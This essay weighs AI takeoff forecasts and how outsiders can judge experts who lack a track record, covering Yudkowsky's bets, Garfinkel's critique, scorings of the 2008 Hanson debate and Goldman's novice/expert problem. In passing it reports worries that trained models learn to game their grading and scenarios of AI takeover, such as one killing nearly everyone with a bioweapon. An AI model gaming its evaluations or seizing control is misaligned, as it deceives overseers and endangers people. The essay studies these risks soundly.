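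The result therefore counts in Yudkowsky's favor on how soon AI would reach this level. It is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, because AI went from 28 points to 35 in a year. Christiano had planned to change his mind if AI won early, because he expected that to count against smooth growth in machine learning. However, two large companies got this result by giving general-purpose models more training and more time to work on problems, which looks a good deal like smooth growth.

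### Betting on the end of the world

The commenter who worked out a date for AGI from Yudkowsky's public remarks relied partly on Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if there are still biological people on the Earth's surface. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the world ended.

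This looks like a bet at even odds, and without interest it would be. But Yudkowsky has had the use of the money for 13 years. If he could otherwise borrow or invest at a real interest rate r, the bet breaks even for him when the chance of doom by 2030 is

1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

At 5.5% interest this comes to about zero, so Yudkowsky could accept the bet without expecting any catastrophe. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

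In 2026 a second pessimist took the same side. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colburn $250 against $500 in 2030, again adjusted for inflation. Colburn has the money for less than four years, so interest makes much less difference:

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even (13 years) | Chance of doom at which Colburn breaks even (about 4 years) |
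|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

Colburn's bet is better evidence of what he believes, although risking $250 doesn't take much conviction. Caplan argues that pessimists who meant what they said would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. That would follow for someone certain of the date, but someone who gives doom by 2030 a 60% chance still sees a 40% chance of living on with the debt.

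Yudkowsky explained in a comment that his bet began as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked whether Caplan would bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit Caplan's luck. He warned that this did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he allowed that people might draw conclusions from the fact that he thought of 2030 at all.

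One of the bets Yudkowsky lost was that AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol. He had sided with superforecasters, but five years later he cited AlphaGo as an event that catches people like Christiano unprepared. Losing the bet is consistent with thinking that AI progress is hard to predict, but it makes it harder to say that his view left him better prepared for AlphaGo than other people were.

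A reader of Caplan's post described an older and more revealing bet. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of this outcome was below 1%. But he could have thought so either because he was sure such an AI would kill everyone or because he doubted anybody would build one.

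None of these bets is about takeoff. Caplan would lose his bet whether AI transformed the economy over a decade and then killed everyone or did both within a week.

### Garfinkel's list

The rest of the record consists of old statements that people judged later. Ben Garfinkel collected several of Yudkowsky's in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced Flare, a programming language for building such an AI, and expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could, but nothing came of the project.

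Garfinkel called some other examples disputable. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a small team that finds some deep insights and writes an AI in its basement that is clever enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought the enormous computing power and data behind modern AI counted against that picture. He also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments about AI risk had gaps too large to justify the 50% chance of doom Yudkowsky remembers assigning at the time, and that Yudkowsky had drawn too much from expected utility theory.

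Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky considered it at least plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. In the passage Garfinkel was describing, Yudkowsky says this "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for the tail end of the process, after the AI has nanotechnology, and he allows some number of years for AI to reach the critical point. Garfinkel put the passage in a footnote and argued, correctly, that the prediction was still very extreme. But a reader who skips the footnote will probably think Yudkowsky was surer and more specific than he was.

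Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Garfinkel had picked examples from Yudkowsky's youth and added disputed claims that Yudkowsky and others still believe. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The institute called the forecast for its own AI "only a guess". Another commenter replied that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. Habryka answered that it still matters whether someone learns from a mistake. Yudkowsky has mentioned his 1999 dates in print, and he thinks it was better to be plainly wrong, and notice, than to hide behind a very wide range of dates.

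Garfinkel had admitted from the start that he was cherry-picking and that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He agreed that cherry-picking is normally bad, even with a warning, but defended it here because many people already respected Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. The defence is reasonable. The list shows that Yudkowsky has expected some things far too soon, but not how often he has done so.

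Only the 2008 example bears directly on fast takeoff. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said he should have put that point differently. He mainly meant that great confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible counterarguments, some of which later appeared and persuaded people. This criticism could still hold if a fast takeoff happened tomorrow, since a correct forecast can be made with too much confidence. Garfinkel also said he would add caveats to the example about expected utility theory, or drop it.

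### Scoring the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky says he did better than Hanson in their 2008 debate. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano reviewed the debate and gave both men some credit. The table also includes Garfinkel's judgement about computing power and data.

| Question in 2008 | Whose view looks better | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| How optimistic to be about AI, and how soon it will come | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
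| Whether general methods will matter more than methods built for one domain | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| Whether a small group could quickly take over the world | Hanson's | Christiano |
| Whether computing power and data will matter more than a few insights | Hanson's | Garfinkel |

Christiano was especially critical of Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had answered 5% for her field. Christiano gave a language model ten of the letter puzzles used in that field, and it got nine right. Kokotajlo added that Hanson's expectation that computer copies of human brains would come before AGI now looks unlikely too.

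Hanson did better on the question closest to fast takeoff. The 2008 debate was about whether something like nine people in a basement could overtake the world. By 2022, AI projects cost billions of dollars, and Christiano thought people were having an entirely different debate, about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion.

Habryka disagreed. He said OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of about ten people to keep advancing the field. He also rejected the comparison with a growing company, arguing that an AI that killed nearly everyone with a $5,000 bioweapon would have taken over without any explosive growth beforehand. Christiano replied that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world, that newer projects were bigger, and that scale and engineering were now producing most of the gains.

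This part of the argument got a rough test ten months later, when Zack M. Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his hypothesis and said he had been moving away from it over the past year. He still thought that many small groups were less than a year behind the leaders, and that a small team with AI coding tools might soon be able to overtake a large company.

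The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was long enough for each side to find successes in it. Habryka, defending Yudkowsky elsewhere, wrote that Christiano had found Hanson's predictions particularly bad, then had to add that Christiano preferred Hanson's on sudden jumps and competition. Overall, Yudkowsky did better on how soon AI would matter, and Hanson on whether a small project could leap ahead of everyone else. But neither had stated probabilities, and Christiano thought scoring the debate was fairly unproductive unless people also made new predictions.

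### The argument over Open Philanthropy's dates

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had held bad timelines and underestimated the danger, and that these beliefs had decided who received money. His examples included Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, with its median about 30 years away, and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky said Carlsmith had committed the "multiple stage fallacy", which means splitting an outcome into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number.

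Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied with forecasts he had collected in 2017, when he asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to draw curves of when they expected AGI. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was also Ord's own. He thought these estimates had held up well.

Ord's figures rebut the claim that everyone at Oxford expected AGI in the distant future. But nobody can yet say that 2034 was right, only that it is closer to what many people in the field now think. The figures also don't show that anyone with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger had controlled substantial funds or publicity. Yudkowsky had asked for that evidence beforehand, saying he knew people were free to disagree in private. Ord's own estimate of the existential risk from AI was 10%, at the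 edge of what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

Another commenter pointed out that people can also be wrong by expecting AI too soon. Anthropic, for example, has said it expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, which is only a few months away. This exchange was about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Even if Cotra were wrong by twenty years about when AGI will arrive, takeoff could still be slow.

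### Kokotajlo's imagined histories

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo put his views on record in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of AI for each year up to 2026. According to the *AI 2027* website, he foresaw training runs costing $100 million, broad American controls on chip exports, and models that do better by reasoning step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted at least one advance too late. He expected AI to match experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022.

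The essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can score it strictly, and Kokotajlo's website has an obvious interest in the successes. But he committed himself to many details in advance, which is more than most people in this dispute have done. The essay's implications for takeoff are a little awkward for both sides. Kokotajlo could hardly have described five years so well if AI progress were as unpredictable as Yudkowsky thinks. But he also thought a hard takeoff likely, so anyone who trusts him because of the essay has a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

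He and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. When they graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026, they found that most of its general descriptions were on schedule, but measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held throughout, events that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. These results are useful evidence about dates, but much weaker evidence about the scenario's most contested claim, that progress will speed up enormously once AI does the research, because the scenario doesn't have that happening in 2025.

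### Sooner and more suddenly

By late 2026, opinions about dates were still very far apart. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). *Forbes Australia* reported that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

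These forecasts concern different events, and AI might take over before it could do every office job well. Even so, Christiano's views have clearly changed a lot since 2022, when he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. Yudkowsky can fairly say that Christiano has come closer to his view of how urgent the danger is.

He can't count this as evidence for fast takeoff, though. Christiano says he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for really helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. That could end in disaster after several years of gradual, very visible progress.

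OpenAI's figures on its own research are more relevant to speed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. The gradual view predicts this pattern, in which AI takes over research one piece at a time while people still do the rest. The figures favour that view only mildly, because such precursors are also compatible with a sudden takeoff. They are also consistent with Steven Byrnes's expectation that AGI will come from a completely different algorithm.

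Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree much more sharply about what will happen to the economy before the end, and other people have now found a way to bet on this question.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has brought dramatic economic change, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether it plausibly has, so Karnofsky has to trust his opponent's honesty and may have to wait until the end of 2044 for a result.

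*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has a closer deadline and a clearer test. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet, and the population figure includes only humans, not AI systems. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

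A win for MacAskill's side, which is betting on fast growth, would support a slow takeoff, because Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its trend until AI kills everyone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 15% growth by 2033 has a 25% chance if the gradual view is right and a 5% chance if the sudden view is right. If the growth happens, the result favours the gradual view 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sudden view by less than 1.3 to 1, partly because AI may be taking longer than either side thought. The bet also can't be settled if AI kills everyone before 2033.

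## How should an outsider judge an expert who has no track record?

Bets on economic growth may eventually show whose view of takeoff is better, but people who fund research, write laws or choose careers have to decide whom to believe before then. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a fake one. Alvin Goldman's novice hears two experts contradict each other and can't become an expert before having to choose. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

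1. the arguments each expert gives
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess expertise think of them, including their degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments, allies, credentials and interests

Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice can't check. Someone who has never trained a neural network can't tell whether Greenblatt or Byrnes is right about how much computation separates a skilled Go program from a superhuman one. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from watching experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because they may only reflect practice at debating. The leading figures in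 the takeoff dispute have had years of practice, and each side has a reply to nearly everything the other says, so this test doesn't separate them very well.

Counting how many experts agree looks easier, but it only helps if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim H and expert Y agrees. Having already taken X's opinion into account, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

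P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, but H is false).

If Y is a devoted follower of X, Y will agree with X's claim whether it is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand such followers. Goldman points out that the same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong. But if Y checks X's reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, Y's agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. The agreement of two such checkers working separately multiplies the odds by nine.

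This came up in the discussion of Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky. One commenter thought critics were forgetting that Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, had worked on the subject for years and held very similar views. Another replied that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to become its director. If so, any director would probably agree with him whether he was right or wrong, and the fraction above is close to 1. But Soares may have examined the arguments critically before he joined, which an outsider can't easily check. If he did, his agreement is some evidence that Yudkowsky is right.

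Credentials have a similar weakness. According to Goldman, they show that established authorities think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can train a model, but no one can examine a candidate on takeoff, because there is no established body of knowledge about it.

A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain or lose without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Such evidence is most useful when only one of two disagreeing experts has something to gain. In the dispute over AI, a company may gain from exaggerating how powerful its products will be or from playing down their dangers, but a researcher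 who has spent twenty years warning of disaster also has a reputation at stake. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder to allow for, because the experts who confirm one another's claims share it.

### Why Goldman gives the record special weight

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, because it gets around the problem that novices can't evaluate esoteric statements. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep turning out to be right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something.

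A success is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many ways to be wrong. If a doctor picks an effective medicine from 10,000 candidates, the odds of doing that by guessing are 1 in 10,000, about the same as guessing 13 yes-or-no questions in a row correctly. Whether takeoff will be fast is close to a single yes-or-no question, so even a correct answer would reveal little about the expertise of the person who gave it.

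Goldman also explains how trust can spread from a few people with verified records, who can train others and vouch for people whose own records nobody has checked. This is how most patients come to trust a newly qualified surgeon. But someone must have a verified record first, and nobody has one on AI takeoff.

*Evaluating expertise*, a post about how to model experts, distinguishes "black box" assessment, which looks only at how accurate someone has been, from "clear box" assessment, which looks at the qualities that ought to make them accurate. Clear box assessment works without the expert's own record, and it may also help in judging how far their expertise extends. But it still depends on other people's records. For example, we have some reason to trust Tetlock's foxes over his hedgehogs only because he and others compared their scores. Those scores came from politics and economics, so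 applying them to takeoff again assumes that skill transfers.

### Original thinkers and reliable probabilities

Garfinkel's post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, recommended giving Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021, called this "transparently false". He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. Ngo argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made any big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

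Garfinkel replied that Ngo was conflating whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel didn't dispute, with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Garfinkel later gave the example of the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously when others dismissed it isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true.

Garfinkel thinks pioneers still deserve somewhat more deference than other people, all else equal, partly because they have had longer to think. But they may be attached to their own theory, and some may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who began as sceptics and were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel conceded that his post had done little to weigh these considerations against one another, so its overall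 advice about deference lacked support.

Garfinkel's distinction is correct, and Ngo's argument mostly helps us decide whom to read. Someone who saw one important problem early may well see the next one early too, and a reader who ignores them because they got a few dates wrong could miss a great deal. It doesn't follow that the reader should adopt their 95% estimate. Ngo himself wrote that when people make big-picture forecasts, deference mainly helps us decide which ideas to take seriously, and matters less for the exact probabilities.

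He also rightly pointed out that when critics compile track records, people who publish probabilities that take other people's opinions into account will look better calibrated than people who publish only their own view. If outsiders defer only to those who look well calibrated, they will be deferring to people who themselves defer to others, and original thinkers will lose influence for saying what they thought.

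Ngo also thought it compelling that the effective altruism movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel wasn't convinced. People had reacted strongly to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on dying "with dignity", although it contained no substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel took this as a sign of how much they deferred to Yudkowsky. To the extent that they did, their agreement isn't independent evidence that he is right.

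### How much do the probabilities matter?

Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's overconfidence makes much practical difference. If Yudkowsky says 90% where 45% would be right, a funder relying on his estimate would value an AI safety project at twice its worth. Ngo considered a factor of two negligible beside the other uncertainties in assessing such a project.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the difference can be enormous when a funder is choosing between causes. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone achieves its full value only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI therefore halves the value of that work, and a 99.99% chance, a figure Shah had heard secondhand was Yudkowsky's, divides it by 10,000. With Garfinkel's milder contrast, the work is 95 times as valuable if the chance of doom is 5% as it is if the chance is 99%.

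Ngo objected that Shah was borrowing one number from Yudkowsky and ignoring the rest of his outlook. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that more money would do little to make AI safe, so a funder who accepted only his probability of doom might spend heavily on work he considers useless. Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, illustrates the problem with a student deciding whether to apply to a university. One adviser thinks the student will probably get in but regret going. The other thinks the student will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. With made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

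| | Chance of getting in | Chance of being happy there | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about admission | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Pessimist about admission | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Averaging each answer, then multiplying | 47.5% | 50% | 24% |

Averaging each of the advisers' answers separately makes applying look far better than either adviser thinks it is. Averaging only their final answers gives about 7%, which is sensible, so the example doesn't count against averaging probabilities in general. Ngo accepts that careful people would combine only the final results, but he thinks this is often impossible when advisers disagree about what is worth achieving. He recommends asking each adviser what to do and then combining the advice, for example by giving each outlook a share of the budget proportional to how useful its past advice has been.

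Ngo admits that records of people's advice are even rarer than records of their predictions, and suggests using predictions as a substitute. Ngo would give more weight to whether the predictions were novel and pointed in the right direction than to whether they were well calibrated. This would favour the excitable economist in the earlier example, so false alarms have to count against an expert as well.

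Deferring to someone can go badly even when they are a good choice. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a researcher named Tsvi wishes he had told people in 2016 that he was working on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting. Tsvi considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the existential risk from AGI, but thinks that so many people followed Yudkowsky into technical research that they neglected trying to persuade everyone not to build AGI. He proposes that people say openly when they are deferring, so that listeners don't mistake Yudkowsky's view for a consensus and can check his reasons.

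Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, replied that people should have deferred less to Yudkowsky from the start, because several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to Dai at the time. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions and that people mistakenly trusted him to choose the strategy too. Tsvi thought that skill at explaining the background was strong evidence of skill at choosing a strategy. Dai's distinction resembles Garfinkel's, and both give readers the same reason to study an original thinker's account of a problem without adopting all of that thinker's conclusions.

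### Can anyone show skill at forecasting extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give no expert's probability of extinction any authority. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and the frequency of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which an outsider has to take on trust.

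An outsider would normally trust a forecaster because of their track record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens were about to land. They think extinction from AI is about as different as an alien landing from the questions on which forecasters have shown their skill. Estimates of that risk also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

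Their most original argument concerns rare events. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and G does too but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they would need about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score. F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck on the other questions hides the difference.

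Those numbers depend heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck on the questions where they agree cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough. Using only rare events reduces the number much more. Suppose one person gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none happens. The result favours the lower forecasts by about 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But hardly anyone has forecast 300 such events, and skill at forecasting dam failures and meteorite strikes might not extend to AI.

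Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to start forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report higher numbers when they are unsure. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average, about 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. This last argument is weak, because the average is also the right figure for deciding how much a precaution is worth.

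If nobody can show skill at these forecasts, low estimates have no better support than high ones. A government that does nothing because the risk is 0.01% relies on an estimate just as much as one that acts because the risk is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. One reader, Aryeh Englander, asked how they could be so unsure of the risk and still say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

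Other critics defended the probabilities themselves. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular ones are too unreliable to guide governments. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), by Molly Hickman of Metaculus, makes a better case. Hickman thinks such probabilities can be useful to policymakers. A summary of her piece adds that they complement scenarios and other qualitative tools, and that they let people see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the point about progress, since they think skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence about a person's future forecasts of milestones.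 The dispute is about whether that skill is also evidence about the person's forecasts of extinction.

Some evidence suggests that such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public for its tournament, and people gave estimates about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

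### What can stand in for a record?

Structured debate is one substitute for a track record, because opponents can find weaknesses that an outsider would miss. Debate changed few minds in the tournament, and some participants later blamed the format. They had to argue through written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another suspected that putting experts and superforecasters in separate teams had made both more stubborn.

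The institute's smaller follow-up, in the spring of 2023, gave debate a better chance of changing minds, because its 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics studied one another's arguments closely. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a test of the limits of this method. Neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to opposing views can't explain the disagreement, since the participants had plenty of both.

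The debate did clarify where the two groups disagreed. The worried group's estimate for 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, but 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over that period, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI might do great harm, and an outsider who heard only the figures for 2100 might think the sceptics considered AI almost harmless.

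Opponents can also agree in advance on near-term signs that would change their minds, as the same 22 people tried to do with their questions for 2030. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Bayes' rule helps explain why the gap is so hard to close. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would have to see something about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A sign ten times as likely, which is very good evidence by most standards, would move the sceptic only to 1.2%, while moving a worried person from 20% to 71%.

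Signs that both sides agree on in advance are still useful to an outsider, because anyone who later explains away a result they had called important loses some credibility. Such signs work best between people whose views are closer to begin with, as Christiano's and Yudkowsky's were when they bet on the Olympiad.

A third substitute, called reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so nobody has to wait until 2100 for the results. Researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. In the tournament described earlier, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

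Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the method may fail for AI. It assumes that working harder brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way of guessing one another's answers. With so little evidence about extinction, extra work may not help. And since the institute has published the tournament's medians, a participant in the next tournament could score well by copying them with small adjustments. Estimates might then converge without becoming more accurate.

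Asking a contrarian to predict other people's forecasts is a fair test of whether they understand the opposing case. Someone who can say accurately what their opponents expect, and why, probably does. An outsider who can't follow the arguments may find this more informative than a fluent debate, though it doesn't show that the contrarian is right to reject the opposing case.

### Acting without accepting anyone's number

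Sometimes the outsider doesn't need to settle whose probability is best. Suppose a disaster would cost L, and a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. If p is the probability of the disaster, the precaution is worth its cost when

p > C / (rL).

An engineer with no track record might say that an old dam above a town has a 90% chance of failing within ten years, when other engineers say 5%. A flood would do £100 million of damage. Moving the town would remove the whole risk but cost £60 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 60%. To justify moving, the council would have to give the lone engineer's opinion a great deal of weight. Inspecting and repairing the dam would cost £1 million and halve the risk, which is worthwhile at any probability above 2%.

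Halting AI development is more like moving the town, because it would be very costly if the danger turned out to be small. Anyone who argues for or against it has to take a view on how large the risk is. Making L infinite, on the grounds that extinction would prevent all future lives, doesn't get around this, because the threshold would then fall to zero and any story about the end of the world, however unlikely, would justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

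They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Garfinkel advised against deferring to Yudkowsky's estimate of the dangers of AI, but he still thought they deserved extremely serious attention. Likewise, the town council should have the dam inspected even if its members think the lone engineer is far too confident, because every engineer they have consulted puts the risk above 2%.
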